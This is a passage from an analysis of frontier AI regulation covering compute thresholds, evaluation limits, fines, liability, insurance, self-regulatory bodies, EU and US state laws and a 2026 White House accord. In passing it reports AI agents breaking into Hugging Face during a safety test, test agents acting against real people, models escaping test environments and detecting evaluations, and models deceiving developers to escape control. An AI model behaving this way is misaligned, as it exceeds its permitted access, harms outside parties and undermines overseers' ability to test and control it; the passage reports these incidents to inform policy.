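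The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is harder to avoid than California's 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. Anthropic has described many of its recent models as using "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations. Some may have used fewer than 10²⁵, but the company hasn't said.

A fixed threshold also lets through more capable models over time, because better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Nesov gives an example, using guesses for both numbers. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and training methods are now three times as efficient, a developer could match it with 10²⁶. That is exactly California's threshold, and one more small improvement would take the new model below it.

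Some gains in a model's abilities don't show up in a count of its training operations. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. California's count includes any further training, but not the extra computing power a model uses to work through a problem when a customer asks a question. A small model can also gain some of a large model's abilities by learning from its answers, without repeating the operations that produced those abilities.

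Outsiders can't easily check how many operations a developer used to train a model, either. Nesov, an informed observer, had estimated that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but he now thinks that several used fewer than 10²⁶, the law's threshold. If he is right, his earlier estimate for those models was at least three times too high and wrongly put them above the threshold. A regulator would therefore need the developer's own records.

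This is a problem for people who want a limit on computing power because they don't trust finer rules. BackslashN worries that international agreements to monitor large computing centres would miss dangerous models trained at smaller ones. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require, which nobody knows yet.

In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators accepted that models from smaller companies, or ones behind the frontier, may later pose a catastrophic risk. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace with training techniques.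 A July 2025 draft of the bill, described by the California Assembly, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that supports stronger AI rules, lists this lack of an updating power among its main objections. California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, so it may well fix an outdated number. Congress passes far fewer, so a federal law with the same flaw could stay outdated for years.

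Thresholds based on spending have faults too. A Michigan bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of how much computation it used, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The bill would cover an efficient model from a rich company but could miss the same model from a company that spent less.

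Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set limits for themselves based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable in that later stage. Legislators could reduce these gaps by using several triggers at once, so that a model that avoids one would still set off another. The rules would then also cover more small developers whose models pose little danger.

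### Why testing is getting harder

A law could base its rules on what a model can do, instead of guessing this from computation or cost. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, pointed out in 2025 that any such rule relies on accurate evaluations. It warned that evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play.

In July 2026, some people who test AI models for danger told Axios that they now had days rather than weeks to study a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. The tests also cost more because harder tasks use more computing power.

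Many frontier models now score so highly on older, routine hacking tests that evaluators struggle to measure what the models can do. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking", and that if every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training their models on it. Replacing such a test can be expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder test of hacking ability. Chris Canal, who runs the company, said that to build it responsibly he would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and bid against hostile governments.

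Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says many of these problems arise because developers let evaluators in voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator in that position can't easily insist on another month. New York's garages and Gujarat's auditors were in a similar position.

A law could solve this part of the problem by guaranteeing evaluators a minimum amount of time, proper access and a budget, which doesn't require anyone to understand AI better. But a law can't stop models from detecting that they are being tested. Chan said this leaves testers trying to work out how a model that detects a test would behave outside one.

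Tests before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal testing. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered the accident a week before the Axios article, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

Government testers have had accidents too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the institute gave AI agents internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took action against real people outside the test. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking evaluations and added tighter internet controls and live monitoring. By October it could resume most of its testing. The controls make another accident less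 likely, but they may also make the tests less realistic, so a safe result may be weaker evidence of how a model would behave with an open connection.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood", so AISI does not treat monitoring as a settled substitute for evaluations. A regulator that relied only on evaluations or only on monitoring would be trusting a method that its own specialists consider unproven.

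### When ignorance is a reason for rules

Ignorance can also be a reason to regulate, because some rules produce the missing knowledge. Mandatory tests produce results, mandatory accident reports let a regulator see patterns across companies, and mandatory records let investigators work out what went wrong.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. The law lets developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own safety measures, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to verify it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first outlined this approach in 2025. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers should begin by making developers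 disclose what they do, because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track".

Commercial pressure makes a legal duty to report failures more useful than a request. A developer that is the only one to publish its failures embarrasses itself, while its rivals and everyone else benefit from the knowledge. If the law requires all developers to report, none of them is put at a disadvantage by doing so. Confidential reports to a regulator could include the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

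The value of this knowledge depends on how long it stays true. Suppose a government must choose between two safeguards for the next five years. One would prevent ten accidents a year and the other none, but nobody knows which is which. If the government picks one today and can't change it, it will prevent 25 accidents on average. If it spends the first year only collecting reports, and then has a 90% chance of choosing correctly, it will prevent an average of 36 over the remaining four years. But if the technology changes so quickly that the reports raise its chance only to 60%, it will prevent an average of 24, slightly fewer than if it had guessed at the start.

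A regulator can also pick one safeguard now, collect reports while it is in use, and choose again after a year. This prevents 41 accidents with good reports and 29 with poor ones, more than either of the other strategies in both cases. The advantage disappears if the law is too hard to change, or if companies have spent so much on the first safeguard that nobody will let them abandon it. Keeping decisions easy to correct, as Collingridge advises, therefore matters as much as the quality of the evidence.

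MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam published in 2020, shows how outdated a fixed measure can become. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it that year, so a legislator might reasonably have written a law covering any future model that reached 90%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. By then the exam could hardly distinguish between leading models. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and developers have stopped reporting their scores. Such a law would now treat most leading models as equally dangerous.

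A bad measure can be worse than useless. If a law judged models by whether their written reasoning looked harmless, developers would have a reason to train them to produce harmless-looking text. That training would damage one of the few means anyone has of seeing what a model is doing. Duties to report and keep records carry less of this risk because they don't reward a particular score. Their main danger is that officials will collect many documents that nobody has the skill or time to read.

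California is now considering going further. In November 2026, a state report recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training and use, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The proposal followed dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments or exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Knowledge of these incidents led to a call for stricter rules, as supporters of reporting would hope. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published several of the cases themselves, so this is only weak evidence that the reporting law produced the knowledge.

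State-set standards would bring back the risk of choosing the wrong measure. Another recommendation, a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, avoids much of that risk. An official can order a shutdown without knowing why a model is attacking other computers, and the company can switch the model back on if the order turns out to be a mistake. The power would be of little use once someone had stolen a copy of the model, or if the first sign of danger was the catastrophe itself.

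## Which rules change what it pays a developer to do?

In the two-company race, each company earned 20 more by rushing than by taking care, whatever its rival did. Unless a safety rule removes that advantage, the companies will keep looking for ways around the rule.

### How big a fine has to be

If a regulator catches every breach, a fine of 20 cancels the gain from haste, and a larger fine makes care the better choice. If the regulator catches only one breach in four, a hasty company expects to pay a quarter of the fine, so the fine has to be 80 to have the same effect. If it catches one in twenty, the fine has to be 400.

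A company can't pay more than it has, though. If it owns assets worth 100, a fine of 400 deters it no more than a fine of 100, because either would bankrupt it. The regulator would then have to catch at least one breach in five to deter the company, and a legislature couldn't make up for weaker inspection by raising the fine.

The table shows one company's average payoff when rushing carries an expected fine of 25, such as a fine of 100 with a one in four chance of detection.

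| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 45 | 5 |
| **Company is hasty** | 65 − 25 = 40 | 25 − 25 = 0 |

Care is now better by 5 in both columns, so both companies choose it, avoid the fine, and get 45 each. Without the rule, both would be hasty and get 25, so the rule leaves each company 20 better off.

### Why it matters who has to obey

Suppose the same rule covers only one of the two companies. That company chooses care and gets 5, while its rival stays hasty and gets 65. The careful company would have got 25 if it had been free to race, so it loses 20 by being careful alone. Anthropic gave much the same reason for rewriting its promise to pause. A rule that covers both companies removes this disadvantage, because neither can win customers by skipping the safety work.

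Whether a one-sided rule still protects the public depends on how the danger arises. In the original example, each hasty company adds to the danger, so restraining one cuts the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 15%. In the version where the danger comes only from the more reckless company, the risk stays at 15%, and the rule only improves that company's chance of winning. Much of the argument about American rules and Chinese rivals depends on which version is closer to the truth. A Chinese model doesn't make an American one less likely to help a terrorist, but if the main danger is that someone builds an uncontrollable AI, slowing only the more careful developers may achieve little.

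A rule needs less force if the companies would rather be careful together, as in the stag hunt. With the payoffs used there, each company does better by being careful if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will be too. A regulator that inspected both and published the results might give them that confidence without fining anyone.

### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

Rules can also fail because they apply to the wrong company. For many AI products, a developer trains a general model and a specialist firm, such as a maker of hospital software, adapts it and sells the result. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a government sets a minimum level of safety for one or both firms.

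The developer first chooses how much to spend on performance and safety, knowing how the specialist will respond. The specialist then improves the model further, and the two share the revenue. The main numerical example is easier to follow in larger units. Suppose each point of safety brings in $1 million from customers, which the two companies split equally, and a company that adds some number of points pays $10,000 times that number squared, so each point costs more than the last.

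With no rule, each company adds 25 points, because another point would cost it more than the half-million dollars it would get back. The finished product scores 50. Each company gets $25 million in revenue from safety and spends $6.25 million on it, for a profit of $18.75 million.

Now the government requires the finished product, which already scores 50, to score at least 40. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 40 whatever the starting score, so it leaves all the safety work to the specialist. This lowers the developer's revenue by $5 million but saves it $6.25 million. The specialist does only the minimum the law requires, so patients get a product that scores 40 instead of 50.

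| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final score | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| Product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| Developer's model must reach 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 | $12.5 million | $31.25 million |
| Model must reach 50 and product 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |

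In this example, a rule on the specialist alone makes the product less safe if it requires a score between 37.5 and 50. Below 37.5, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Above 50, the rule makes the product safer, although the developer still leaves the work to the specialist. If the required score is too high, the specialist abandons the product unless the developer helps.

A strong rule on both companies (the last row of the table) doubles the product's safety and raises both companies' profits. They could in principle agree to this without a law, but a binding rule lets each rely on the other. Without one, the specialist, which moves last, could add only 25 points after the developer had added its 50. The specialist would then make $31.25 million, compared with $25 million if it kept the agreement, and the developer would be left with $12.5 million. Expecting this, the developer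 wouldn't add its 50 points.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever costs rise in this way and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without the rule. Letting the companies bargain over how to split the revenue doesn't prevent this. A weak rule on both companies can also backfire, but a rule on the developer alone never does. This is a reason to doubt the popular idea that governments should regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying models.

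However, the result is a theorem about a simple model, and nobody has measured the effect in the AI industry. The model has only one developer, so it doesn't capture a race, and it assumes the regulator can measure safety exactly. The rule backfires by displacing safety work that customers were already paying for. Customers pay very little to prevent catastrophes, so a weak rule against catastrophic risk would displace less of this work.

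### Four instruments

A fine punishes a company for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Governments have other ways to change how much a company gains by rushing, and the table compares four of them.

| | What it does to the payoff | What someone has to know | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval before release** | A hasty company can't sell its model. | The regulator must recognise a dangerous model before the public uses it. | A model that passes the tests and misbehaves later, or does harm before release |
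| **Liability for harm** | A company pays for the damage it causes. | A court must know who caused the harm and what it cost. | Harm that nobody can trace, or that the company can't pay for |
| **Compulsory insurance** | A hasty company pays a higher premium. | An insurer must be able to tell a hasty company from a careful one. | Risks that insurers can't price or won't cover |
| **Rewards for safety** | A careful company earns more. | The government must know which work makes models safer. | Ordinary research that companies relabel as safety work, or a reward too small to matter |

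The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard way of choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that a company often knows more than a regulator about the risks of its own business, and that liability lets it use that knowledge to decide which precautions are worth taking. Liability also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong. Regulation is better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause or could probably avoid being sued. Shavell expected many dangers to call for both.

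Shavell's test favours liability for some harms from frontier AI and regulation for others. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. Liability also suits a case where a chatbot gives one customer bad advice, because the damage is limited and the customer knows whom to sue. But a catastrophe could ruin the company that caused it and destroy the evidence, so for that kind of harm the test favours regulating in advance.

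### Approval before release

A regulator that blocks a release takes away the company's chance at the prize. A hasty company with a careful rival has an 80% chance of winning 100, so a block costs it 80 on average. If the regulator had a one in four chance of detecting haste, it would need a fine of the same size to deter it, but it can block a release even when the company has no money to pay a fine.

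Imperfect tests can work. If they stop half of all hasty releases but pass careful companies, the average prize for racing against a careful rival falls from 80 to 40, while a careful company can still expect 50. If the tests fail safe and unsafe models equally often, companies earn nothing extra by being careful and go back to racing. The success of an approval system therefore depends more on how well its tests distinguish safe models from unsafe ones than on how strict they are.

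Every developer, however careful, also has to wait for its result. If all wait equally long, none loses ground to a rival, but customers get new models later. An article from the think tank Brookings, *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), called licensing impractical and anti-competitive. It proposed technical and behavioural standards instead, enforced by a dedicated regulator.

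Approval also has no hold on a model that a company keeps for its own research, unless the law covers internal use.

### Liability for harm

In the two-company race, haste adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If a court would make the hasty company pay 200 for a catastrophe that its haste caused, haste would cost the company another 20 on average. That cancels the gain from haste without anyone having to tell the company which precautions to take.

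If victims can prove who was responsible only half the time, the damages have to be 400. Proof could be hard to get. A criminal who attacks a power grid might use several companies' models and some free software, and each developer could argue that the attack would have succeeded without its product. Courts could partly solve this by requiring developers to keep records of how people use their models, but they could do little about a model that someone had stolen or downloaded.

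Suppose instead that the harm is 1,000 but the company can pay only 100. It expects to lose 10 and gain 20 from haste, so it races. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court would award.

How well this describes the largest developers depends on the size of the disaster. Anthropic's $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit would cover an accident many times larger than the $1 billion in damage that California's law treats as catastrophic. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, but it couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, because its shares would probably lose most of their value when people learned it was responsible. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas 2026), by a Harvard law student, predicts that developers will discount the risk of catastrophic damages for this reason. Damages also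 couldn't compensate the people killed in a pandemic.

One proposed remedy is to charge companies heavily for near misses. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a laboratory's computers and does $10 million of damage, and the break-in had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. A court could add $1 billion to the damages, which is a trillion dollars multiplied by that chance. A large developer could pay this, so the threat would be credible. But someone has to estimate the chance, and an estimate of 1 in a million would reduce the extra charge to $1 million. Thomas objects that legislators or courts would also have to define a near miss, and that either would be too slow for a technology that changes this fast.

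### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can work even when a company couldn't pay for the harm itself, because the company pays the premium beforehand. Suppose the law requires the company that can pay only 100 of a harm of 1,000 to insure for the full amount. If rushing adds 10 percentage points to the risk, it raises a fair premium by 100, far more than the 20 the company gains by rushing.

The calculation works only if the insurer can tell which companies are hasty. If it charges everyone the same premium, a hasty company keeps everything it gains by rushing and no longer has to worry about the damages. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

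Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) asks when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh the carelessness that being insured can encourage. Insurers can leave part of each loss with the policyholder, set premiums by individual risk, inspect, refuse to cover careless companies and pay for safety research. Sometimes they have even lobbied for stricter laws. In other cases, they have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout concludes that insurers can add little where products are merely defective, since customers and courts already punish that. They can do more about catastrophes that hurt third parties, where market discipline is weak and people judge risk poorly.

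He doesn't expect the ordinary insurance market to take this on by itself. His proposal is a law that requires the few largest developers to insure against the catastrophes that normal policies exclude, preferably through a single specialised mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. With only one insurer, none could win business by going easy on a developer. The members of a mutual also share its losses, so each would have a reason to object to a careless rival. The law would forbid a developer to meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned alone. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which may gain from such a law, though he states that it did not fund the research.)

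Insurance cover can be too small for the premium to deter a developer from skipping tests. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. If skipping a month of tests adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, the fair premium on a $500 million policy rises by $5 million. A developer that gains an extra $500 million by releasing the model a month early, as in the example at the start, will pay the higher premium.

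Insurers would also struggle to set the price. The closest comparison is insurance against hacking, where data about losses is secret and soon out of date. According to Thomas, insurers failed for decades to make their customers more secure. They have done better in the past several years, but mostly by insisting on familiar precautions such as prompt software updates. AI insurers could probably make a careless developer adopt its rivals' basic security in the same way. They would find it harder to reward precautions against a kind of disaster that has never happened, because they have no record of losses from which to judge what works.

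### Paying companies to be careful

A government can also close the gap by rewarding care. A reward of 20 for care has the same effect on a company's choice as a fine of 20 for haste, but the government has to pay it to both careful companies, 40 in all, every time they race. A fine that deters both companies costs little beyond the inspections.

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues for rewards partly because Congress is more likely to pass them. He proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government contracts, and a presidential medal. He models the tax credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research into rare diseases. Drug companies had plenty of money but spent it on more profitable illnesses. In the decades after the law passed, regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. Arbel believes AI developers neglect safety in a similar way.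 OpenAI publicly promised one of its safety teams 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but by his account the team got 1% to 2%.

Customers could get a credit too. Arbel suggests, as an illustration, a tax credit of 10% on the price of AI services that pass a safety certification. Anthropic had $17 billion of sales in July–September 2026, so the credit would be worth up to $1.7 billion to its customers that quarter, enough to make certification commercially important. It would also give foreign developers who wanted American customers a reason to seek certification, much as US efficiency credits led appliance makers in other countries to redesign their products.

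The main difficulty is deciding what to reward. Work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable, and Arbel cites studies in which scores on safety tests rose along with general ability. A company can also claim the subsidy for research it was going to do anyway, in which case the government will have paid for no additional safety work. Arbel replies that it would be irrational for companies to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, but claiming it for research already planned doesn't require an elaborate scheme. He and a co-author have designed audits to prevent this, though the auditors would have to distinguish safety work from capability work, which researchers themselves find hard.

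His evidence for prestige is weaker than his case for tax credits. He points out that workplaces in a voluntary federal safety programme, which get a flag and a listing on a government website, have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But the programme admits workplaces that meet its standards, so many of them were probably already safer than average before they joined.

His opening example, car safety, shows both the use and the limits of rewards. Ford tried selling seat belts as a $9 extra in 1956, but safety gave it no advantage over Chevrolet. In 1959 Volvo made three-point belts standard and let its competitors copy the design, yet federal law didn't require belts in new cars until 1968. A reward can help someone invent the AI equivalent of the seat belt, but the least careful developers may not install it until the law requires it.

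### Letting the industry write rules under supervision

Each of these instruments requires people who understand the models, most of whom work for developers. American finance has dealt with a similar problem for decades through supervised self-regulation, in which an industry body writes and enforces the rules, while a public agency approves them and can overrule the industry body.

The best-known such body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 firms that trade securities for the public. As Thomas describes it, a brokerage must join FINRA to do business. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, so it isn't limited to government salaries. It can fine its members, suspend them or ban them for life. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its major rules and requires most of its directors to come from outside the industry.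 Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

Thomas proposed a body like this for AI in April 2026, with compulsory membership for frontier developers. It would pay enough to attract experts, update its tests without waiting for Congress, and hold every member to the same standard, so that none would have to take precautions its rivals could skip. His plan depends on membership being compulsory. Most of the large developers already belong to an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, but it has no legal power over them.

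Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July. His proposed body would set thresholds on a series of ability tests, and any model that exceeded them would count as a frontier model, whatever its size or country of origin. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

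At first, developers would choose whether to submit their models, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis writes that formal rules "could quickly follow" but sets no date. During the voluntary stage, developers' commercial incentives stay much as they are now. A developer that holds a model back for 30 days while its rival doesn't will bear the commercial cost of the delay alone. This stage could still produce better tests, but it can't show whether the body is able to restrain a company that wants to release its model.

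Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doesn't think the industry's own efforts will be enough. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) argues that developers' decisions have to serve the public interest. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that President Trump's non-binding accord with AI companies leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The same objection applies to the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan. It has less force against Thomas's version, in which a public agency would have the final say over the rules and could sue if the industry body failed to act. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, would give industry bodies a narrow role alongside public oversight.

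Both sides can cite the record in finance. In 1994, researchers showed that dealers on the Nasdaq market kept their profit margins wide by avoiding certain price quotes, and the industry's own regulator hadn't stopped them. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the regulator's board. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud for years while his firm was a member of that regulator. Thomas argues that a fraudster could hide among thousands of brokers more easily than a careless developer could among perhaps a dozen members.

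A small membership weakens the penalties, however. FINRA can expel a brokerage because its customers can move to another one the next day. Expelling one of the three leading AI developers would disrupt thousands of businesses and might wipe out a trillion dollars of shareholders' money. If the members don't believe the body would ever expel one of them, the chance of punishment in the fine calculation is close to zero, however severe the written penalty. Suspending one model while leaving the company's older ones on sale would be a more believable threat.

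The body could also lose in court. Cato, a libertarian think tank, warns that Congress can't simply copy FINRA for AI, because a private body's powers to write rules, investigate companies and punish them each raise a different constitutional question. Opponents of a similar authority for horse racing have already challenged it on such grounds. To address this, Thomas would give a public agency the final say on every rule and penalty. The agency would need its own experts to use that power well, so the government would still have to compete with developers for some of the people it had hoped the industry would supply.

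## Do the present rules bind the companies?

Few of these instruments exist in American law yet. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model before selling it. The European Union and several US states have binding rules, most of which require developers to write down how they manage serious dangers, follow what they wrote and report accidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though governments have become less keen on regulating AI overall.

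### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required developers to document how they built and tested a model, tell businesses that build on it what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of the training data. For models released before then, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

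Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model above its compute threshold poses such risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act doesn't define an adequate evaluation, but a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that follows it can use it to show it complies with the Act, while other companies have to convince the European Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

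Under that chapter, each developer is expected to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. Developers still choose their own limits, as they do under their voluntary frameworks, but they must justify them to an office that can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for a model's withdrawal. The Commission gained these powers, and the power to fine, only on August 2, 2026, so for the first year developers had legal duties that it couldn't enforce.

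### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the two while they were still bills and found the same core duty in both: a large developer has to publish a document explaining how it assesses and reduces risks and how it secures its models.

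| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in annual revenue |
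| **Main duties** | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| **Who enforces it** | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| **Largest fine** | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

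Illinois has a similar statute, SB 315. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, finds that all three state frameworks combine public disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million.

California's law makes a company keep the promises in its framework, but the company can rewrite them. If it changes the framework in an important way, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. A company whose framework contained a promise to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, could remove it in the same way.

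The states also define a reportable accident narrowly. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that their definitions generally require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a loss of property. They make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape control. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a state's power to require a report might have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. A regulator that wants to act before a disaster most needs evidence from near misses like this one.

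### How large are the penalties?

Anthropic had $17 billion of sales in July–September 2026, or about $7.7 million an hour. At that rate, its sales matched California's maximum fine for a single violation in about eight minutes, and New York's in about 23.

In the earlier example, a developer gained $500 million by skipping a month of tests. At $1 million per violation under California's law, the attorney general would have to prove 500 violations to take that gain away, even if the state caught the company every time. A fine of this size can persuade a company to file a document it had no strong reason to withhold, but it is too small to persuade a company to delay a month for tests.

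The EU's fine depends on sales in the previous financial year, so although it looks far larger, it can be small relative to the current sales of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's quarterly sales had risen about twelvefold in a year. A year of sales at the summer 2025 rate would be less than $6 billion, so a fine imposed in late 2026 could be at most about $170 million, less than one day of Anthropic's current sales.

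The limit on fines will rise in 2027, when the Commission can base it on 2026 sales. Anthropic took in more than $28 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone, and 3% of that is about $850 million. The threat of a fine that size would outweigh a $500 million gain if the Commission caught about three breaches in five, but few regulators catch that many, and the Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum.

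The Commission can first ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, then fine it for refusing. If a company earns more than 3% of its sales in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it more than the largest fine. How seriously developers take the threat of withdrawal depends on whether they believe the Commission would disrupt the European businesses that use their models.

### What can the enforcement record show?

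It is too early to judge these laws by counting fines. By December 2026, the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, and investigations of large companies usually take longer than that. New York's law had not yet taken effect. In any case, a year with few fines could mean that companies are obeying, that nobody is checking, or that officials are still investigating in private.

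Changes to releases would be better evidence, because they cost a company money. The best-documented changes in 2026 had explanations other than the rules. Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI paused training after its agents broke out of their test environments. In June, the Trump administration caused foreign customers to lose access temporarily to Anthropic's Fable 5. California's law may have made OpenAI more careful to follow its published framework, but the company said it paused because of its security failures and the model's abilities, and outsiders can't tell how much the law contributed.

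In September, eight months after California's law took effect, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether companies were following their own commitments. These groups want stronger laws, and they overstate the point, because California requires developers to publish some information. But a state can enforce a company's framework only if it can find out what the company did, and published reports won't reveal much about a test that staff quietly skipped.

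WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, predicts that the new Democratic majorities in Congress will use hearings and subpoenas to ask how developers test models before release and monitor them afterward. A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal records, though not to delay a model's release. Lawmakers might learn more from those records than from a year of public reports.

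### A White House accord with no penalties

The accord President Trump reached with AI companies on September 29, 2026 is the clearest case of regulatory engagement without penalties. Six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell other developers' models as well as their own, did not sign.

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to some deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent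 board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the accord.

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents accessed Hugging Face's systems in this way, so the controls address a real problem. But the standards are internal, so each company can decide how strict its own will be.

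A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A developer could sign an audit contract on December 31, meet its own deadline, and receive no findings until long after it had released its next few models. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, the same arrangement that produced many false pollution reports in Gujarat.

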